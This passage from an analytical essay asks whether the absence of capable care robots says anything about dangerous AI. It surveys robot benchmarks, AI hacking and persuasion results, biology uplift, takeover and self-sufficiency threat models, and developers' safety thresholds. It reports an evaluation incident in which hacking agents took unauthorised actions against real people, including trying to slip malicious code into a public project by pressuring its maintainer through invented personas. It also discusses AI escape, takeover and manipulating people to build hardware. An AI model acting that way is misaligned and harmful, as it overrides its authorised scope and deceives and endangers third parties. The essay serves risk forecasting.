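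A robot strong enough to hold up a grown man when his knees give way is also strong enough to break his arm. The nappy test largely avoids this problem, because almost any robot could lift a two-month-old. But a baby is easier to injure and can't say what hurts. A machine might therefore pass Frey's test and fail Brooks's, or the other way round.

The robot also has to interpret signs of distress. A groan may mean effort or pain, and Frey says a baby's cry may likewise mean real distress or mild frustration. A model that processes sound and video can make a reasonable guess, but it may be too slow. Frey imagines emergencies in which a robot has 200 milliseconds to decide, and a model that takes even one second to answer can't catch a man who is already falling. A faster control system has to catch him, and it has to choose the right action without step-by-step reasoning.

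When the man is upright, the robot notices that his pyjamas are wet. He sees that it has noticed and says "please don't tell my children". Brooks asks when the robot should keep the secret and when it should override his wishes for the sake of his health. Brooks expected early robots to follow rigid rules, and a robot with human-level intelligence to weigh the considerations and explain its decision. Current language models can do much of this in conversation. The job also requires remembering for years who knows what, and they are weaker at that.

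Language models can now do most of the talking and much of the social reasoning in Brooks's test, but lifting, touch and quick reactions remain unsolved. Brooks more or less expected conversation to come before physical help. In January 2018 he predicted that conversational agents able to keep track of a long context would reach laboratories no earlier than 2023 and users around 2025. He expected robots that could help old people with several physical tasks no earlier than 2028.

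### Household and care robots in late 2026

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks reviewed that forecast in the summer of 2026 and declared it safe eighteen months before its deadline. He found no solid demonstration, meaning "one that works again and again", of a robot getting someone out of bed, washing them or helping them use the toilet. A robot that could do several of these was even further off. In 2018 he had hoped that governments would foresee the shortage of carers and pay for the basic research, but he now thinks he was far too optimistic.

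Most research on home robots involves no physical contact with people. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, graded robots on six household tasks in February. Robots had folded laundry and tidied a bedroom reasonably reliably in laboratories. Cooking a simple meal was at the earliest stage, and watering plants, cleaning a kitchen and taking out the rubbish fell in between. None of the six tasks involves handling a person. Amazon's Vulcan robot, which adjusts its grip well enough to pick up a bag of sweets, works in a zone people must stay out of. The system in the study closest to physical care is a self-driving wheelchair that carries passengers around Narita Airport in Japan once they are seated.

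Success rates depend heavily on the setting. The figures below come from separate tests with separate standards, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Task | Success rate | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Folding napkins (DYNA Robotics) | 99.4% | More than 850 napkins in a 24-hour run without human help |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts (Physical Intelligence) | 95% | Known types of clothing |
| Folding harder items such as jeans (Physical Intelligence) | 75% | Known types of clothing |
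| Handling objects in simulation | 89.4% | Software only |
| Putting away toys, making beds, folding towels (Figure) | 56% | 30 unfamiliar homes |
| Real household tasks | 12% | Robots' performance in 2025 |

The simulation and 12% numbers come from Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), part of the 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The household tasks it covers include folding clothes and washing dishes. The gap between 12% and Figure's 56% doesn't measure a year's progress, because Figure tested only three chores, and its robot had already learned all three elsewhere.

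Figure's test was otherwise strict. The company's chief executive announced on 17 September that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and released four hours of video (Adcock, 2026). Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report, describes the scoring. Depending on the task, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, fold a towel completely and place it in a basket, or pull the pillows and the corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and leave them flat. It got no credit for partly completing a task, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure. Figure had collected no data in the homes and did not adjust the software between them.

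Forecasters could learn much less from an earlier Figure demonstration. The robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher without help, in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes, but The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company did not give an error rate or say how many attempts the demonstration took.

Demonstrations can also hide a human operator. Rivière and Denain judged that 1X's robot NEO did not appear to be working autonomously when the company showed it watering plants. 1X has also planned for its staff to operate the robot remotely in customers' homes when it can't do a chore. Remote operation makes the date of the milestone uncertain, even though a family that needs help may not mind it if they trust the person watching through the cameras. Brooks has already had to decide whether to count driverless taxis as driverless,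 because remote staff answer passengers' calls and send the cars instructions, and gig workers shut doors that passengers left open.

The machine closest to Brooks's eldercare worker is AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid from Waseda University in Tokyo. Reuters described a demonstration in February 2025 in which AIREC put one hand on a man's knee and the other on his shoulder and rolled him onto his side, as carers do to change an adult's nappy or prevent bedsores. Figure's chores don't involve physical contact with a person. But one successful roll doesn't show that the robot can do it repeatedly, and Shigeki Sugano, who leads the project, did not expect care homes to use AIREC until about 2030.

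### Is progress now fast?

The best evidence for fast progress is a comparison within Figure's test. The company trained two versions of its software with the same design and the same examples of the three chores, but it first trained one of them on Index, its large collection of data on how people move and handle things. That version completed 56% of the tasks, and the other completed 9%.

The sixfold difference suggests that robots lag at least partly because they lack data, not only because evolution had a long head start. It also supports Wozniak's view that a robot would have to learn chores by watching people, though not his "never". Figure says Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, as much as 2,100 people would produce by recording themselves day and night. The company has also committed $3.5 billion of computing power to training.

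The 9% comes from a weaker version that started with no prior training, whereas Figure's previous model was built on existing software that could already process images and language. Nobody outside Figure can tell from these two numbers how much better the new robot is than the old one.

Even so, the result weakens a complaint Brooks had made only weeks earlier, that no laboratory had shown a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. He dismissed the usual videos as "humanoid theater", filmed on sets with wide walkways and no people around. Figure's robot worked in real houses it had never entered before and squeezed through tight spaces to make beds. The three chores did not require climbing stairs or working around a frail person, so Brooks could fairly say that the harder part remains.

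Brooks (2026) predicts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the dexterity of robots in actual use will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" after 2036. He also thinks walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to have close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems. His record on robots is good, but "no earlier than" forecasts come true if nothing happens, so they don't show that he would see a breakthrough coming. In 2018 he supported his pessimism by noting that a robot hand his company sold in 2017 had the same basic design as one he had programmed in 1977, but Go programs also had a long record of slow progress before AlphaGo.

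There are better reasons to doubt that success with towels will soon carry over to people. A video of a nurse turning a patient shows where she puts her hands, but not how hard she presses unless she is wearing sensors. Robots also learn partly by failing, and a company can let a robot drop ten thousand towels but not a baby. A simulated baby is useful only if it squirms and bruises like a real one. A failed attempt usually does little harm in housework, where Physical Intelligence's bedroom robot often needs a second try. Rivière and Denain could also treat slowness as a minor fault, since the owner of a robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry can do something else meanwhile. Slowness is a more serious fault in a robot helping a man out of bed, because he can't wait halfway.

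Caution may also delay the milestone after the technology is ready. A care home that could be sued over one broken hip has good reason to wait until others have tried the robots, and parents have even more reason to wait. Forecasters who want to know how far robots have come should therefore look for trials much less demanding than Frey's test, such as a robot getting the same volunteer out of bed every morning for a month without a remote operator.

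## Whether caregiving ability tracks the abilities that matter for risk

No family can yet leave a frail adult alone with a robot, and that may stay true for years. How relevant this is to dangerous AI depends on how many of a carer's abilities a dangerous system would also need. A carer needs strong but gentle hands, good balance and very fast reactions. It also has to recognise people, understand them, remember them for years and hardly ever make a serious mistake. A system that breaks into computers could do without hands or balance, though it might well need memory and an understanding of people.

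### Hacking

A hacking agent types commands, reads the output and chooses the next command. It never physically touches the machine it attacks, and it can think for minutes before each step, while a robot steadying an old man has to react in a fraction of a second.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well leading models can hack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range. By December two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted weakness, so the models had to find routes that the designers had not intended.

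The figures below come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be harder to break into. These are good reasons for caution about the result, but a robot body would not have helped the models get past safeguards or defenders, or make up for the lack of a head start.

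The models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, but it solved none of the challenges in the top category, "Elite".

An AISI test in July 2026 accidentally showed what such agents can do outside a simulation. In 122 runs, the institute gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with safeguards off and real internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations without permission, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found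 no evidence of real harm. Some runs contained errors that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, and the institute could not tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

AI's hacking ability has not yet led to a wave of attacks. In November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Software makers were fixing record numbers of flaws, but experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Someone who doubts that AI hacking is dangerous can reasonably cite this. The failures of home robots would be a much weaker reason for doubt, since Figure's robot was still failing at 44% of its bed-making, toy and towel tasks in September, less than three months before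 AISI published the Zero Energy results.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is one ability that a carer and a dangerous AI system might share. Carers routinely have to persuade people. The robot that Brooks imagines, for example, has to encourage its ageing owner to do things for himself, and judge when encouragement stops being good for him.

AI systems are already good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. The AI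 systems still shifted opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years.

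The AI systems seem to have won by producing more text. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI systems down and shortened their messages to match, their advantage disappeared, at least over debaters who had practised against them. People changed their views more in conversations with more checkable claims, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much change as accurate ones. A carer needs a different kind of persuasion, because a long list of facts won't persuade a confused man to get up when he doesn't want to.

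The danger depends partly on how long the persuasion lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither group's effect on donations was detectable months later. Anyone who wanted to change a population's attitudes for long would probably have to keep talking to people.

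All the conversations were in text between strangers, and people may be more persuasive face to face, so a body could help a persuader. But a propagandist who can hold a million text conversations at once has little reason to wait for robots that can talk to people in person.

### AI research and unsupervised work

Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments on remote computers and interpreting the results. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. In November, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that delivers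 models to users.

The two headline numbers measure different things: Anthropic's is a share of the work done there, while OpenAI's is a success rate on assigned tasks. Each company also evaluated itself, and Anthropic used ratings from its own models. The trend is still clear, and robots played no part in it. AI research needs physical work mainly for chips and data centres, which people build.

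Acting for long periods without supervision has more in common with caregiving. Brooks's robot has to manage its own accounts and bills, and an AI system trying to keep running without permission would need similar skills. The robot also has to keep track of who knows what, who ought to know it and whose information is out of date. This helps a carer decide what to tell a visiting daughter, but it would also help a liar judge which lies people will believe.

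Some caregiving abilities do matter for risk, but they can be tested without a robot. Brooks's dialysis-ward planner runs entirely in the cloud. He compares its assignment to the jobs senior military officers expect when a conflict breaks out unexpectedly. A system that could plan on that scale would be much more worrying than one that could change a nappy, and it could be developed without any progress in touch or balance.

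### Biological weapons

Physical skill most plausibly limits misuse in biology, where laboratory work is done by hand. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

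The trial suggests that written advice doesn't teach a beginner to handle cells. Much of that skill comes from practice and is hard to put into words. The trial is therefore evidence against the simplest account of the risk, in which anyone can get a weapon by asking a chatbot.

The trial supports a fairly narrow conclusion, though. A trial of this size can miss a modest effect, and it used models from mid-2025. The participants were also beginners. A trained biologist already has the manual skill and may lack only some knowledge or a plan, which is what a language model is best at supplying.

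Care robots have little bearing on misuse risk, because the person misusing the AI can do the physical work. If an attacker did want to automate that work, laboratories already use machines that measure out liquids. These machines stay in one place and handle standard containers, so they don't need the ability to handle a moving baby. We could therefore infer little from progress on the nappy test about whether AI could teach a novice to keep a culture free of contamination.

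### A carer must not fail, and an attacker can

Care also differs from attack in how much failure it can tolerate. Suppose a robot helps a man in or out of bed safely 99.9% of the time. At two uses a day, it reaches 1,000 uses in about 16 months. If the accidents are independent, the chance of getting that far without one is

0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 37%

To have a 95% chance of 1,000 uses without an accident, the robot could afford only about one accident in 19,500 uses.

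Now suppose that a hacker's agent has a 5% chance of breaking into a network each time it tries. The chance of at least one success in 60 independent tries is

1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95%

A machine can therefore be too unreliable for caregiving but still reliable enough to be useful to a criminal. The success rates above are invented, but measured rates have been well above 5% on easy targets. In earlier tests on small, undefended networks, AISI found that a version of Mythos Preview completed one cyber range in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. The agents began those tests with a foothold inside the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain.

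The calculation overstates the attacker's chances, partly because repeated tries at the same target are seldom independent. A model that lacks a necessary skill will keep failing for the same reason. On Zero Energy, for example, one model failed every time and two succeeded every time. If a 5% success rate means that attacks always work on one network in twenty and never on the other nineteen, sixty tries at a single network have the same 5% chance of success as one try. A thief who doesn't care whom he robs can get back to about 95% by trying 60 different networks, but that doesn't help an attacker who wants to shut down one particular power station.

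Failures can also alert defenders. During AISI's July test, unusual network traffic set off an alarm, and the institute stopped every run within an hour. An attacker with a 5% chance of success per try is nearly certain to succeed eventually if he can keep trying. If each failure carried a 10% risk of exposing him and ending his campaign, his chance of ever succeeding would drop to about 34%. It therefore matters a great deal that the Zero Energy test had no security team.

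Defenders may not be able to use AI as freely as attackers, however. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, argued in September that this imbalance would probably lead to more attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Unlike an attacker, a defender who lets an agent change a company's systems has to worry about breaking them, which puts the defender in a position closer to the carer's.

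A long plan is harder than a single break-in because every step has to work, but retries help here too. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at each of ten steps has a 35% chance of finishing. If it can notice its failures and try each step up to three times, that chance rises to 99%, assuming the tries are independent. The models in the Zero Energy test recovered from setbacks in this way. According to Constantin, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

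Some harmful plans don't allow retries. An AI system caught trying to escape its developer's control might never get another chance. Such an escape requires reliability much closer to a carer's, so an agent's unreliability is more reassuring here than it is for ordinary crime. But forecasters can measure that unreliability directly on software tasks, so they don't need to infer it from how often a caregiving robot drops someone.

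### What the absence of care robots is worth

Bayes' rule gives an estimate of how much the absence of a good care robot should reassure a forecaster. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that some dangerous capability is near. She guesses that the chance a good care robot would already exist is 5% if the capability is near and 2% if it isn't. Both guesses are low because robotics lags far behind other areas of AI and most routes to danger don't go through it. The absence of such a robot should then lower her estimate only from 10% to about 9.7%.

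No such robot exists. The likelihood ratio of that observation is 0.95 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.97. It changes the odds of danger from 1:9 to about 1:9.3, so her forecast falls only slightly, from 10% to 9.7%.

Different guesses would change this result little. If she thought a care robot had a 20% chance of existing if danger is near and a 2% chance if it isn't, its absence would still lower her forecast only from 10% to 8.3%.

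The arrival of a good care robot would be much better evidence than its absence. With the original guesses, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.02, or 2.5, and her forecast would rise from 10% to about 22%. That increase makes sense if the breakthrough came from a general advance in learning, which might also improve other abilities, but less sense if the robot's makers had simply collected enough recordings of nurses. So the arrival of such a robot may be a fair warning, but people tend instead to take reassurance from its absence, which is weak evidence.

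### When AI would need robots

One danger would plausibly come only after robots. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI takeover, described a milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence at the start of 2026 that she calls a completely self-sufficient AI population. It consists of AI systems and the chips, factories, power supplies and robots that sustain them. The population is self-sufficient if the AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly dropped dead.

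Robots would have to repair the power grid and the data centres, or the AI systems would soon shut down. For the systems to grow, the robots would also have to mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Eventually they would run short of materials and have to invent replacements. Cotra also requires that the robots be in place. An AI system that could run a power station might not save itself in time if people had never allowed it to run one.

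She chose this milestone because it connects directly to human extinction. AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain their own hardware would destroy themselves too. If this is right, the absence of capable robots offers real protection. Suppose our forecaster is worried only about this danger and thinks there is a 0.9 probability that such robots would already be at work if the danger were near. With the other figure still at 0.02, their absence would cut the forecast from 10% to about 1%.

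This is the best argument for taking comfort from clumsy robots, but Cotra herself points out its limits. AI systems might reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need, perhaps in secret. They might also take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical tasks. She writes that we "certainly shouldn't wait" for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before taking precautions. She thought one might exist within five years and probably would within ten.

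The argument also assumes that whatever causes the extinction plans ahead and needs to survive. The state of the power grid would not hold back a person who used AI to make a pandemic pathogen, or an AI system that caused a catastrophe by mistake.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all real influence over the future but may stay alive and even prosper. Only extinction removes the workforce, so an AI system that governed a living population would still have human workers such as electricians.

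Caregiving is the wrong test of physical ability, even for extinction risk. Robots that maintain power lines need dexterity, strength and the ability to cope with unfamiliar damage, as care robots would, but they don't need to be gentle or win anyone's trust. They can also break things and try again, and engineers can redesign a factory to suit them, which isn't possible with a person who needs care. The absence of care robots is a rough sign that general-purpose repair robots don't exist yet either, but repair robots could arrive first.

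### People as hands

As Shevlane and colleagues noted, people can supply an ability that an AI system lacks. Some will act on its advice because it is usually good, others for money, and some may not know who they are working for. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point in reply to the objection that AI has no body. They treat a robot body as one channel of influence alongside software, communication networks, organisations and human operators. In their view, a body widens what a system can do, but a system can have serious effects without one.

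AISI's July test contains a small example. The agent could not approve its own code, so it tried to get a person to approve it. It also sent messages meant to persuade other people to run malicious files. The people it needed were all strangers it could reach by typing.

The example also shows that a system relying on people to act for it is limited by their ability to refuse. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A system that can keep trying can easily complete a task that needs one gullible person out of thousands, but it is far harder to get hundreds of people to cooperate for months without any of them going to the police, unless the system already controls something they depend on. Hackenburg and colleagues' results don't settle how much cooperation AI could obtain, because giving away part of a £1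 bonus is a very small favour.

Relying on people would therefore slow an AI system down and expose it to discovery, which provides some protection. But that protection comes from human suspicion and good security, so it would disappear if people became used to taking instructions from software, even if robots never improved.

### Weapons with bodies

Autonomous weapons are the clearest case of a danger that needs a physical machine. A weapon that chooses and attacks targets without a person's decision has to move, sense its surroundings and aim. This is one good reason for the European Union's code to list control of physical systems.

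The tasks a weapon must perform, though, are much easier than caregiving. A drone flies over the stairs and clutter that stop a household robot. It touches nothing until it reaches its target, and it doesn't need to be gentle then. An army can also tolerate frequent failures. If a cheap drone hits its target one time in ten, an army can send thirty and have about a 96% chance of at least one hit, provided the misses are independent and the defences don't adapt.

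Recognising people is the main ability that a care robot and a weapon share. Brooks's robot has to work out who has come into a room from partial cues such as clothing and movement, and to know who should not be in the house. The same skill would help a weapon find a particular person. But even for this shared ability, the weapon can be ready long before the care robot, because a careless army may accept a system that is often wrong, while the robot has to keep recognising the same few people correctly as they age.

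Successful care robots would add a new risk, because if a company sold a million machines strong enough to lift a man, anyone who broke into its network could take control of them all. AI would then be more dangerous at the point when people who rely on the nappy test would consider it proven safe.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

The remaining defence of physical milestones is more philosophical. Some people hold that general intelligence requires a body, so a machine that can't cope with the physical world can't be truly intelligent, however well it talks. Applied to danger, the argument goes roughly like this:

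1. Animals learn by predicting what their senses will tell them, acting, and correcting their mistakes against the world itself.
2. A language model learns mainly from what people have written, so its understanding is second-hand and limited by what the writers knew.
3. General intelligence therefore needs something like an animal's contact with the world.
4. Only a generally intelligent machine could be seriously dangerous.
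5. Care is among the hardest tests of that contact, so machines that fail it are not close to being dangerous.

The first step of the argument is largely right, and it may help explain why robots that learn from text alone are so clumsy. It is also a reason to take progress in robotics seriously, because a machine that learned about the physical world as well as a mouse does might become much more capable if it were made larger.

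The second step is weaker than it used to be. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, so the models can discover things that no writer knew, as AlphaZero did in chess. An agent on a computer network is also acting on something real when it tries a command, reads the error message and corrects itself. A defender of embodiment could reasonably reply that the network then serves as a kind of body. But that body has no hands, so watching a robot change a nappy doesn't show how well an agent uses it.

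Brooks, who has spent his career on robots, also says that his planner need not be embodied, though it must be "well grounded in what it is to be human". He notes that aeroplanes fly faster and further than any bird but still can't take off from the ground and perch in a tall tree. He means this as a warning to engineers who think they have nothing left to learn from biology. It applies equally to people who are reassured by what machines can't do, since aeroplanes can drop bombs without being able to perch.

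The fourth step fails for the narrower dangers. The models that broke into Zero Energy did so whether or not they count as generally intelligent. The step is more plausible for a world takeover, which would require dealing with surprises that no training covered. Cotra notes that agents still lag behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. These gaps matter both for a takeover and for looking after one man for twenty years, so a believer in embodiment has some grounds to think both abilities may arrive together. But developers are at least as likely to close both gaps in software first, since office work also needs them closed and will pay for it sooner.

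### A verdict for each danger

The table gives the weight that today's lack of care robots deserves, taking each threat model separately.

| Threat model | Reassurance from the lack of care robots | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | None | Models already break into well-protected simulated networks, and an attacker can afford to fail |
| Large-scale persuasion | None | The advantage appears in text, though it fades within months |
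| Automated AI research | None | The work is mostly done on computers, and AI's share is rising quickly |
| Biological weapons | Almost none | Manual skill does limit novices, but the attacker supplies the hands |
| Escape from human control | Slight | Long-term memory and reliability matter for both, but software tests measure them better |
| Takeover with people doing the physical work | Slight | Needing people's help brings delay and a risk of discovery |
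| Autonomous weapons | None | Flying and aiming are much easier than handling a person safely |
| Extinction caused by AI that needs to survive | Substantial, for now | It would need robots to run mines, factories and power stations, though not gentle ones |

The last row is the strongest reason not to dismiss physical milestones altogether. But waiting for the ability in that row would be the most foolish, because several of the others could do enormous damage first, and a system that had already taken control could have the robots built.

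## Indicators derived from ways AI could do harm

Nobody designed the nappy test to detect dangerous AI, so its poor showing is hardly surprising. A forecaster who wants a better indicator can begin with a harm and work back to the ability that would make it possible:

1. Name the harm, and decide how severe it must be to count.
2. List everything an attacker or an AI system would have to do to cause it.
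3. Find the step that stops people today.
4. Design a test of whether a model gets them past that step.
5. Set the level of performance that counts as crossing the line.
6. Decide in advance how to respond.

People who choose intuitive milestones don't ask what stops attackers today. If thousands of attackers can already do something, a model that can also do it adds little danger.

### A threshold for new biological weapons

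Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that roughly follow this pattern. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, includes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons.

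| Step | How Anthropic fills it in for CB-2 |
|---|---|
| Harm | An event as bad as COVID-19 or worse |
| What attackers must do | Design the agent, check that it works, formulate it and spread it |
| What stops them now | They would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| Test | No fixed test |
| Level | With the model, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could do the whole job without such a specialist |
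| Response | Extend existing filters, access controls and security to more uses, and brief policymakers on the likeliest routes |

Anthropic compares the team's chances with what they would be if the best AI models available were those of 2023. If each new model were compared with the previous one instead, it would add only a little, and no release might ever seem to reach the threshold.

The test is the vaguest part of these indicators. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, arguing that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. This is reasonable, but it loses some of the benefit of committing beforehand, because the same people decide what counts as evidence and then judge it.

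An exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is an example of such evidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's report on the model. Participants had 16 hours to produce a technical report with the model's help. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

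Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. The exercise supports this fairly well, because the threshold concerns a rare specialist's judgement, whereas the model mainly saved time.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their thresholds differently, so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. In the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, the lower biological threshold resembles CB-1. A model reaches the higher one if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole process through laboratory equipment without human help. The second condition is a rare case in which physical work counts towards a biological threshold. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework is based on how much additional severe harm a model would let attackers with low to medium resources cause.

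A threshold's usefulness depends on how developers respond when a model reaches it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. It argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development.

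Responses can also fail in practice. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

### Precursor capabilities

A developer that learns of a dangerous ability only when a model has it may have no time to prepare. Developers therefore look for precursor capabilities, weaker abilities they expect to appear first. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that this works only if such precursors exist and testers can detect them early enough.

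A precursor ability can fail as a warning sign if the dangerous ability follows too soon for the testing schedule. Suppose the gap is four months and a company tests every six months. If the timing is random, there is a one in three chance that no test falls within the gap, and the testers find the dangerous ability without having seen the precursor first.

Anthropic's first policy dealt with this by requiring a safety buffer, which meant that its tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below the threshold even if its scale increased sixfold. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area were not designed to show this, and that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. In October 2024 it also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because three months had left too little time for thorough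 testing.

There may also be no gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability, if a single advance improves both. Barnett and Thiergart think that better methods of drawing out a model's abilities could have this effect. To show how much such methods can matter, they cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. When researchers on Project Naptime gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

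A success proves that a model has an ability, but testers may fail to find an ability that the model does have. Even a well-chosen indicator is therefore more useful for warning of danger than for ruling it out.

### Canaries

People were proposing early signs of human-level AI before AI companies had set capability thresholds. In *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020, Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, called these signs "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of gas. His candidates included programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. He expected these signs to leave ample time to prepare for human-level AI.

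Nearly seven years later, all three of Etzioni's canaries have arrived in part, but as with translation, none has a clear date. Driverless taxis carry passengers, with help from remote staff. Doctors use AI for many tasks, but no system does a general doctor's whole job. AI systems now do a good deal of AI research, though they are still poor at deciding what is worth studying.

Capability milestones differ in how well they indicate danger. Driving and medicine each require many abilities at once, and models learned to hack without mastering either. Formulating learning problems is a much better indicator, because it is part of automating AI research.

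In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a more systematic way to choose canaries. Experts list the abilities that an outcome would require, then draw an arrow from each ability to the others that depend on it. An ability with many outgoing arrows is a good canary, because progress on it should ease progress on several others. In their example for human-level AI, flexible memory was one such canary, and Cotra still counted it among the gaps in 2026.

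The method makes experts state their assumptions, so others can challenge them. But the arrows showing which capabilities depend on others are still guesses about how machines will come to do things. In 1979 Hofstadter would have drawn an arrow from general intelligence to championship chess, because he expected a program to need the first for the second, but programs later beat the world champion without general intelligence.

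### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks how well models complete long tasks alone, a more general ability that several threat models share. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure for software work.

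Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. Skilled people do each task against the clock, and models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If *b* is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon has an 80% chance at a one-hour task and a 20% chance at a 16-hour one.

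In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By January 2026 the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with Rein, who co-wrote the paper. That is nearly six times as long, which fits the faster pace people now usually quote of one doubling every four months.

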